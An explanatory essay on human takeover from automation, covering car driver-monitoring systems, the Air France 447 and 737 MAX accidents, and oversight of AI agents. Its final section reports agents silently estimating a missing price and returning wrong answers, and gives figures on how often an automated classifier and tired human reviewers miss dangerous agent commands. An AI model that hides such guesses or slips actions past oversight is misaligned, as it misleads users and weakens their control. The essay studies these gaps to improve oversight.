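Super Cruise, which General Motors introduced in 2017, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. A light bar at the top of the wheel is green while the system is steering, flashes green when the driver has looked away for too long, and flashes red when the driver must take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds beeps or a vibrating seat, then a spoken warning, and finally brakes to a stop and calls for help. A driver looking ahead should easily notice the light bar, but someone looking down at a phone may need the sound or vibration.

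Ford's BlueCruise also has a hands-free mode and a camera on the steering column, and the NTSB has described its workings in more detail. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the side windows, the central screen and the footwells. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks anywhere else without a break, the warnings escalate:

| Time looking away | What the car does |
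|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shows a message, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument display |
| 8 seconds | Adds the chime if the first alert was silent |
| Later | Sounds a continuous alert and adds a haptic warning |
| Last step | Brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane markings |

The count restarts too easily. In the cars the NTSB examined, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds was enough to restart it. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat, spending 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without an alert.

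The camera system doesn't try to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in steering, but it only works when the driver is steering. Hands-free driving therefore removes the drowsiness check on long, uneventful trips, which can make a driver tired.

### Two drivers the camera judged attentive

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. A car ahead of the Ford had just swerved to avoid the Honda, much as the leading car did on Victor's test track, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

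The driver had been following directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, in three glances of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, each followed by a glance at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. The system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

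Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter standard. It requires an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any half-minute, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The NTSB uses this standard to show what Ford's system lacked, but the standard might not have produced another alert in time. If the driver looked at the road for two seconds after the alert eight seconds before the crash, the count would have restarted with too little time left to reach ten. The camera module stored only the last five seconds, so nobody can check whether the driver did.

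Even Euro NCAP's thresholds would let a driver look away nearly 60% of the time, by repeatedly looking away for just under three seconds and back for two. That is still much better than 96%, and a two-second look gives the driver a reasonable chance of noticing a stopped car, whereas a 0.2-second glance gives very little.

Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. For the last five seconds before the crash, the camera system classified her as looking through the windscreen. A photograph the camera took two seconds before the crash showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

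NTSB investigators recreated her position with another driver in a similar car. When he looked at a phone resting on top of the wheel, the system consistently classified him as looking at the road. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A torque sensor might not have detected her distraction either, because her forearms were resting on the wheel.

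The car's other systems were unlikely to compensate. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, because a sign or bridge can look like a stopped car from a distance, and braking suddenly for a false alarm is dangerous. The owner's manual doesn't specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking needs a high degree of certainty, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current versions to react in these conditions. A driver who had seen the car slow for moving traffic all evening could easily have expected it to slow for a stopped car too.

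The NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short glances away, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road behind it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also urged NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. From version 1.4, drivers can't use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, according to the news site ArcaMax. But the NTSB concluded that an updated version of BlueCruise wouldn't have prevented the crashes, according to CBT News. ArcaMax also reports that NHTSA was still investigating them.

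### Do cameras make drivers safer?

Having a camera doesn't guarantee a good rating. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) gives the results:

| Rating | Systems |
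|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link |
| Poor | The other 11, including Ford BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) |

A good rating requires a system to monitor both gaze and hands and to use several kinds of escalating alerts. The testers also check whether the system notices a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand or a weight on the wheel. Because the rating covers more than monitoring, including whether the driver takes part in automatic lane changes, Super Cruise's higher rating than BlueCruise doesn't prove that its camera is better. The Tesla software tested predated the recall. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, in each category at least one system performed well, and a software update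 alone might fix some of the faults.

The ratings measure whether safeguards are present and work in a test, not whether they reduce long glances or crashes. The evidence on those effects is indirect. In Victor's test-track study, drivers who got reminders watched the road more, but they had also received different instructions, and many still crashed.

An IIHS study by Cicchino (2024), cited by the NTSB, compared crash rates for Nissans and BMWs with Level 2 systems with those for similar cars that had only features such as collision warnings and automatic braking. The Level 2 cars didn't crash less often. The study covered model years 2013 to 2019 and compared cars by whether they had Level 2, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a camera.

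Counts of reported crashes don't settle the matter either, because companies learn of crashes in different ways. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford, which uses a camera to monitor drivers, reported 35. But Tesla's cars automatically report many crashes to the company. Ford's data system didn't transmit whether the airbags had gone off, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum.

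Tesla's count is incomplete too. Its cars mostly send data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, according to NHTSA.

A manufacturer could get a much clearer answer by randomly setting some cars to alert drivers after three seconds of looking away and others after five, then comparing how often each group takes long glances away from the road. Comparing crashes would require a very large fleet because crashes are rare, but long glances are common and the camera already detects them.

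### Europe's dispute over hands-free driving

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for Level 2 systems in Europe and elsewhere. It defines a driver as disengaged when the system determines that they are unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. This is close to a definition of lost situation awareness, but the sensors can detect only its physical signs. A car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both.

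If the driver seems disengaged, the car must give distinct warnings. If the driver doesn't respond or take the necessary control, the car must come to a complete stop. According to the regulation's introduction in the Official Journal of the European Union, monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", and drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed an extension of these rules that would let a car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it on all other roads. The main safeguard is that the driver must remain "visually engaged", which the car checks by monitoring whether they are looking ahead.

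The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit group that campaigns for safer roads, opposes the extension. It argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that people get worse at supervising as the car does more. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects that drivers would remain fully legally responsible for manoeuvres they may have only a split second to correct.

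The council is right that gaze doesn't prove attention, and the regulation itself includes the same caveat. But requiring drivers to hold the wheel wouldn't prove attention either. It made no clear difference in Victor's test-track study, and the Autopilot investigation found many crashes among drivers who had satisfied a wheel sensor. If a car uses only one check, gaze is the more useful one, because a driver who isn't looking can't respond to a hazard that the car has missed.

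The case against letting the car start overtaking by itself is stronger. Drivers who choose to overtake have a reason to check their mirrors first, but if the car starts the manoeuvre, they may not know about it until it begins. Checking that the driver is looking ahead doesn't solve this, because someone watching the lorry in front would pass the check even if they hadn't noticed a motorcycle coming up in the next lane.

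ETSC also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, since Europe has no equivalent of the American reporting requirement. The agency could find patterns like the one in the Autopilot crashes, but only if it learns of individual crashes. The NTSB has recommended that new Level 2 cars in the United States automatically notify their manufacturer after a reportable crash, and a European agency would need a similar system.

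## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: taking over amid several alarms

Airline pilots can also fail to cope with a sudden takeover, even though they train for emergencies, work in pairs and usually have more time than drivers. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after a pilot took manual control within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed another 346 people. In both, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. Several alarms went off in all three cockpits, but none identified the fault.

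### Four minutes and 23 seconds

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the Air France flight from its recorders. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, at about 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. The measured speeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected without advance notice.

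| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds, and one co-pilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agree again |
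| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns and the stall warning stops |
| About 2 minutes 15 seconds | The pilot flying lowers the nose and the stall warning returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

This was a very fast takeover by the standard of the car experiments. But the pilot flying, the less experienced of the two, raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and within a minute it was stalling.

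A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does with the stick, but without reliable airspeed readings they had dropped that protection, so the crew had only a stall warning.

To handle the original fault, the pilots only had to keep the wings level and hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust until the ice in the probes cleared, which usually takes a minute or two. Even in its degraded mode, the control system tended to keep the aircraft level if the pilot made no nose-up or nose-down input. A driver seven seconds from a crash has to act quickly, but this crew could have taken time to think if their first few stick movements had been gentle.

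### Why the crew didn't recognise the stall

The autopilot alarm was much more noticeable than the drop in airspeed that had caused it. The crew therefore knew they had to fly the aircraft before they knew what was wrong. They looked for the cause on a central screen that lists failures, which showed a changing series of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the flight protections. There was no message about unreliable airspeed, although the computers had detected the sudden fall in several of the speed readings.

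Some of the information was misleading. The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude fall by about 300 feet, which may have prompted the pilot to climb. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the crew could have concluded that flying too fast was the main danger. The aircraft then began to shake, as it does near a stall, and the pilot may have taken this for another sign of excessive speed. He later cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

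The flight director, which uses green crossbars to show a pilot where to point the nose, may have misled him too. The bars disappeared when the airspeeds became unreliable, but they came back several times on their own, whereas the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button. Shortly before the long stall warning, the bars indicated a climb. The BEA suggests that their return made the guidance look trustworthy.

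Noise from another alert made the long stall warning harder to notice. The alert, for leaving the selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning began. The crew could have silenced it with a button that wasn't lit. One of the pilots, perhaps hoping to stop the noise, instead pressed the lit amber button next to it, which was for a different class of alert.

The stall warning was a synthetic voice repeating "Stall, stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. Nothing on the displays specifically confirmed it, because the marker for the stall speed disappears when the computers reject the airspeeds. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds it sounded. The BEA couldn't determine whether they failed to hear it or didn't believe it, but most crews who heard a stall warning in earlier airspeed failures had considered it irrelevant.

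When all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. If the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning. The warning's behaviour probably didn't decide the outcome, because the aircraft was by then falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and the BEA thought it was almost certainly too late to recover. But it deprived the returning captain of a clear sign of what was wrong.

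### An automatic system that kept coming back

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked on the aircraft Boeing originally delivered.

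MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors measured too high an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

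On both flights that crashed, and on the flight before the first crash, the left sensor read far too high. This false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall. It also made the airspeeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit disagree, which triggered an alert for each. When the crews retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

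| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | How the crew used the trim switches | Cut-out switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous flight of the Lion Air aircraft | About 20° | Countered several movements | Off, on again, then off for the rest of the flight | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Left on | 189 people died |
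| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully | Off, then apparently on again | 157 people died |

Turning off the two cut-out switches on the control stand disconnects the stabiliser from its electric motor, which stops MCAS. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight did this after MCAS had moved the stabiliser several times. He turned the switches back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned them off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

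The crew of Lion Air 610, facing the same fault, countered the first two stabiliser movements and then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. Each time, the trim switches seemed to solve the problem, at least briefly. This may have made it harder for the crew to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, the failure for which the checklist prescribes the cut-out switches.

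The Ethiopian crew did use the switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Turning off the motor also disables the trim switches on the control wheel, which are the easiest way to undo what MCAS has done. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two short stabiliser movements made with those trim switches, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on, presumably so they wouldn't have to pull so hard. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

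Pilots can't safely draw a single rule about stall warnings from these accidents, because the Air France 447 crew needed to lower the nose in response to a correct warning, while the stick shaker on the 737s was wrong and lowering the nose would have made things worse.

### The response that Boeing assumed

Aircraft makers have to show regulators how dangerous each failure would be, which depends on how they expect pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it with the normal controls and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column. It also assumed that they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. The assumption about immediate action came from guidance by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the relevant passage does not specify a number of seconds.

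The first movement lasted nine seconds, and the Ethiopian captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. That is longer than a driver's 2.72 seconds, but a driver who gets a takeover request knows that a response is needed. The captain had to pick out one problem while the column was shaking and the instruments disagreed.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so these pilots faced no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", according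 to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

Based on those assumptions, Boeing classified the failure as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure can reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The loss of airspeed readings on the A330 had the same grade, which was also based on an expectation that pilots would keep control and quickly find the right procedure.

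After the accident, European regulators had test pilots repeat the A330 failure in a simulator and left its severity rating unchanged. The tests are reasonable evidence that a prepared pilot can handle the failure, but much weaker evidence that a crew can handle it when it happens unexpectedly at night. Driving studies have the same limitation, because volunteers who are waiting for a takeover request are a poor guide to drivers on an ordinary commute.

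The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, considering every alert a fault could produce, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft. It also wanted better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. An FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that the existing methods weren't good enough, and the guidance on safety assessments dated from 1988. The NTSB sensibly asked for more than a longer response time, because another ten seconds may not help a pilot who picks the wrong procedure.

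### Ranking alarms and naming the first action

American certification rules already require much of what these crews lacked. Rule 25.1322 in the federal code requires alerts to help the crew identify a problem and decide what to do, and to be intelligible even when several appear together. It ranks alerts by urgency. A warning requires the crew to respond immediately, a caution requires them to be aware immediately and respond later, and an advisory requires them to be aware and may require a later response. Designers must also prevent unnecessary alerts.

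One fault can set off many alerts, so ranking each alert separately isn't enough. A blocked probe or a bad sensor affects every system that uses its readings, and each may produce its own alert. The NTSB therefore recommended standards for diagnostic tools that would make the failure clearer and direct pilots to the most important action. On the A330, such a tool could have displayed a message that the airspeed was unreliable, followed by an instruction to hold a given nose angle and thrust.

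The A330 could have warned its crew about the blocked probes, because its computers had a check designed to detect when several were blocked. The BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning for such cases. By February 2019 the recommendation had been closed, and the response to it was rated only "partially adequate". The 737 is a harder case, because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. The aircraft could still have displayed a message that the sensors disagreed and that the stall warning might be false.

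Suppressing minor alarms would also have helped on Air France 447, where an altitude alert competed with the stall warning. But a rule meant to prevent false alarms silenced the stall warning below 60 knots, while the aircraft was still stalled. It is safer to lower the volume of a minor alert while a major one sounds than to switch off an alert whose data look implausible.

The BEA's other proposals dealt with the displays. It wanted regulators to consider an instrument showing the angle of attack and a visual stall warning to accompany the sound, and to review when the stall warning cuts out. It also said the flight director should either disappear during a stall warning or give the right guidance, and asked for a review of whether pilots should have to switch it back on themselves.

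### A way to switch it off without letting go

A pilot who has to take over must be able to disconnect the autopilot at once. Rule 25.1329 requires a quick-disconnect control on both control wheels, or their equivalent, so that either pilot can use it without letting go of the controls. Disconnection must trigger a distinct visual and audible warning, so that the pilots don't mistake an accidental disconnection for normal flight.

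Neither requirement would have helped against MCAS, which worked only when the autopilot was already off. Another rule, 25.672, covers systems of this kind. It requires that pilots be able to counter a failure at first without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. The trim switches under the pilot's thumb allowed a quick response, but they stopped MCAS for only five seconds. The cut-out switches kept it off, but they were away from the control wheel and also disabled the electric trim.

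A better design would have one control that stops the automation for good and leaves the pilot's own controls working. If that isn't possible, the instructions need to give the order of actions, which here meant trimming the aircraft back to level before turning off the motor. In an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to turn the cut-out switches off and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The second crash came four months later, so better instructions alone didn't solve the problem.

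Boeing then changed the software. According to Boeing, MCAS now operates only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes mean that crews will have to take over less often and will find it easier when they do. Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training.

### How far this applies to cars

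Professional training makes pilots better prepared than drivers, but it has to match the emergency. All three Air France pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 15 months before the accident. The exercise was set just after take-off, with the flight protections working and no alarms. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure, or manual flying, at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. This is the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about, and here it affected professional pilots.

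Having two people also helps only if they share what they know. On Air France 447, one pilot flew while the other looked for the fault, which is the standard division of work. The second co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, and the nose came down for a while. He then went back to diagnosing the failure. The A330's sidesticks make it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing, especially at night. When the second co-pilot eventually took control, his colleague took it back almost immediately, and neither man announced that he was taking over.

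Drivers have to handle the problem alone and usually have much less time than pilots. The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot alarm and the long stall warning, and the Lion Air crew fought MCAS for more than six minutes. A driver with ten seconds can't work through a list of messages, so the case for one clear message and one first action is stronger in a car. But a driver can usually see the hazard through the windscreen, while pilots in cloud at night depend on instruments that may be wrong. Most importantly, a car can often stop if nobody takes over, while an airliner has to keep flying.

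### Training or design?

The case for blaming the pilots or their training has some merit. The Air France pilot moved the stick far too much, and pilots learn how to respond to a stall in their first hours of flying. The earlier Lion Air crew survived the MCAS fault by using the existing switches. Better training in manual flying might have saved the A330, and the BEA recommended it, including exercises that take pilots by surprise. Air France added simulator sessions with high-altitude flying and approaches to a stall.

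Pilots can't practise every version of a fault, and a real one may look nothing like the exercise. The BEA found that crews in other cases of lost airspeed at cruising altitude hadn't used the emergency manoeuvre, and neither had the Air France 447 crew. Even the earlier Lion Air crew, who landed safely, needed several MCAS activations to find the remedy and then briefly undid it. Three crews responded to the MCAS fault in three different ways and two of them crashed, so the design depended too heavily on which crew was flying.

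Indonesian investigators blamed design, training and maintenance for the Lion Air crash. According to Euronews (2019), they wrote in their final report that pilots had never been told how to respond quickly when the automatic system malfunctioned. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and saw Boeing's part as the start of the chain of events. The lack of instructions is a failure of training, but Boeing, as the designer, was best placed to know what the pilots needed to be told.

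French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally liable for the Air France 447 crash. In April 2023 a court acquitted both companies of manslaughter because it found no certain causal link between their careless errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. It fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

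The appeals court's wording goes further than that of the BEA, which doesn't assign blame and listed the pilots' actions among the causes. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a pilot's mistake can cause a crash while the responsibility lies with the companies that chose the alarms and training, particularly when they had seen the problem before. In the year before the accident, Air France crews had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on the airline's A330s and A340s, seven of them with a stall warning.

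## AI agents on computers: pausing, stopping and taking over a task

AI agents are language models that use software tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task a person has described. They hand control to the person when they reach a login page, get stuck or come to a step that needs approval. An agent filling in a web form can usually stop and wait, whereas an airliner has to keep flying while its crew work out what went wrong. In most of the agent's handovers, it doesn't matter whether the person responds in three seconds or three hours, so there is no time budget and no need for an equivalent of a car's automatic safe stop.

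Taking over a task doesn't help once the agent has done something that nobody can reverse. An agent can email a customer or delete a folder faster than a person can read what it is doing, so it has to ask before taking such actions. The person can take as long as they like to decide, but they may face dozens of requests in an afternoon and stop reading them.

### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. It merged Operator into ChatGPT agent six months later and has since replaced that with ChatGPT Work.

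According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator asked users to take over the browser to log in, enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It asked for approval before significant steps such as submitting an order. On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise closely. Like Level 2 driving, watch mode relied on the user to catch mistakes.

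ChatGPT Work is closer to Level 3. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes a laptop or turns off a phone. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes four main reasons for a pause:

| Reason for the pause | What the user gets | How the task continues |
|---|---|---|
| A new website | A request for permission, by default | The user allows the site |
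| A sign-in page | A form for the username and password, with the site's address and a preview | ChatGPT resumes in the signed-in session |
| A booking, payment or other step that is hard to reverse | A request for confirmation in the chat | The user confirms |
| ChatGPT is stuck | A request to take over the browser on a phone or computer | The user completes the step |

Users can also take over when nothing is wrong, but they have to ask ChatGPT, which replies with a link to the browser. This is less direct than a brake pedal because it depends on a response from the agent the user wants to interrupt.

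The username and password go straight from the form to the remote browser without reaching the model. A second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes broader protection in the previous product, which took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. On the current help page, OpenAI promises privacy only for what users enter in the sign-in form, so anything else they type after following a takeover link may not be private.

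Hiding the screen from an agent during a takeover makes it harder to hand control back. A car's sensors keep tracking the traffic while a person steers, but an agent that takes no screenshots has no record of what the person changed. ChatGPT agent tried to continue from where it stopped, and sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

Takeover requests can also fail because the controls don't work, which could kill someone in a car. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after the feature launched, describes failures that only wasted time. In Safari on a Mac, the agent asked the reviewer to take over when the interface had frozen or the login panel hadn't appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer was able to take over and solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent then finished the job.

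MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate a user's Mac while it is locked, behind an overlay that reads "Codex is Using Your Mac" and prompts the user to press a key or click to unlock it. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, touching the keyboard or pointer locks the Mac again, and Codex can't unlock it until the user has done so by hand. Anyone nearby can therefore interrupt Codex, but taking over requires being able to unlock the Mac.

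### Noticing that an agent has made a mistake

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that shows the agent's browser beside a written log of its actions. The user edits and accepts a plan before the agent starts, and can pause the agent at any point. The user can also take control immediately by clicking in the browser. A notice then confirms that the user is in control and asks them to tell the agent about any changes, which is a simple way to fill in what it missed.

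Magentic-UI sorts actions into three groups to determine when to ask for approval. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and clicking a button might, since a click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. For actions in the third group, a separate language model determines whether each one needs approval.

Asking for approval before irreversible actions protects users from unwanted purchases but not from wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology company run three tasks at once on Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached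 the right answer. Estimating a price does no irreversible damage, so it wouldn't trigger a request for approval, which makes it equivalent to a silent failure at Level 2.

In a second study, 12 people checked finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so part of that gap may be due to easier tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

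The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another group of 12. People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The group was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a clearer display could be worse than a cluttered one if it makes people more confident in wrong answers.

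### Approval and stop controls in a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets the user choose how often it asks. Anthropic's documentation describes these modes, among others:

| Mode | What happens before Claude acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Claude edits files in the working folder without asking, but asks about most other commands |
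| Plan | Claude proposes a plan and normally waits for approval before editing |
| Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks risky ones |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs without a check |

Pressing Shift and Tab together switches to the next mode, and a status bar names the active one. The names can mislead, because "accept edits" also lets Claude delete files in the working folder. The shortcut normally leaves plan mode, but if Claude is waiting for a decision on its plan, the same keys approve the plan. A user who wants to back out has to press Escape first. This inconsistency seems likely to cause the kind of mode confusion that Mercedes-Benz tried to prevent with coloured lights.

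Pressing Escape also interrupts Claude while it is working, and pressing it twice opens a list of earlier checkpoints. Going back to a checkpoint can undo bad edits to a file, but it can't unsend an email.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some requests, although people may have more reasons to dislike a plan than a command.

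An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

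Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the test setting could have influenced the result in either direction. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but they had less to lose than a developer with a real customer database. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the setting, because the testers had the same incentives throughout, although people who get through 50 requests in a session may be people who read less anyway.

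Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a tired human reviewer behind the classifier would have made almost no difference in this experiment. A reviewer who read every command closely might have made more. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

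In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests don't make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a bad decision does less harm whether a person or software makes it.

Asking less often would only partly help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make one request for every 125 actions. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. The request also has to make the danger obvious, for example by stating what the command will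 delete instead of printing the command.

### How often people step in

The same study shows how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

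Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approvals have fewer other ways to object, so some of the interruptions may replace refusals. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how often users stepped in before a mistake had done harm.

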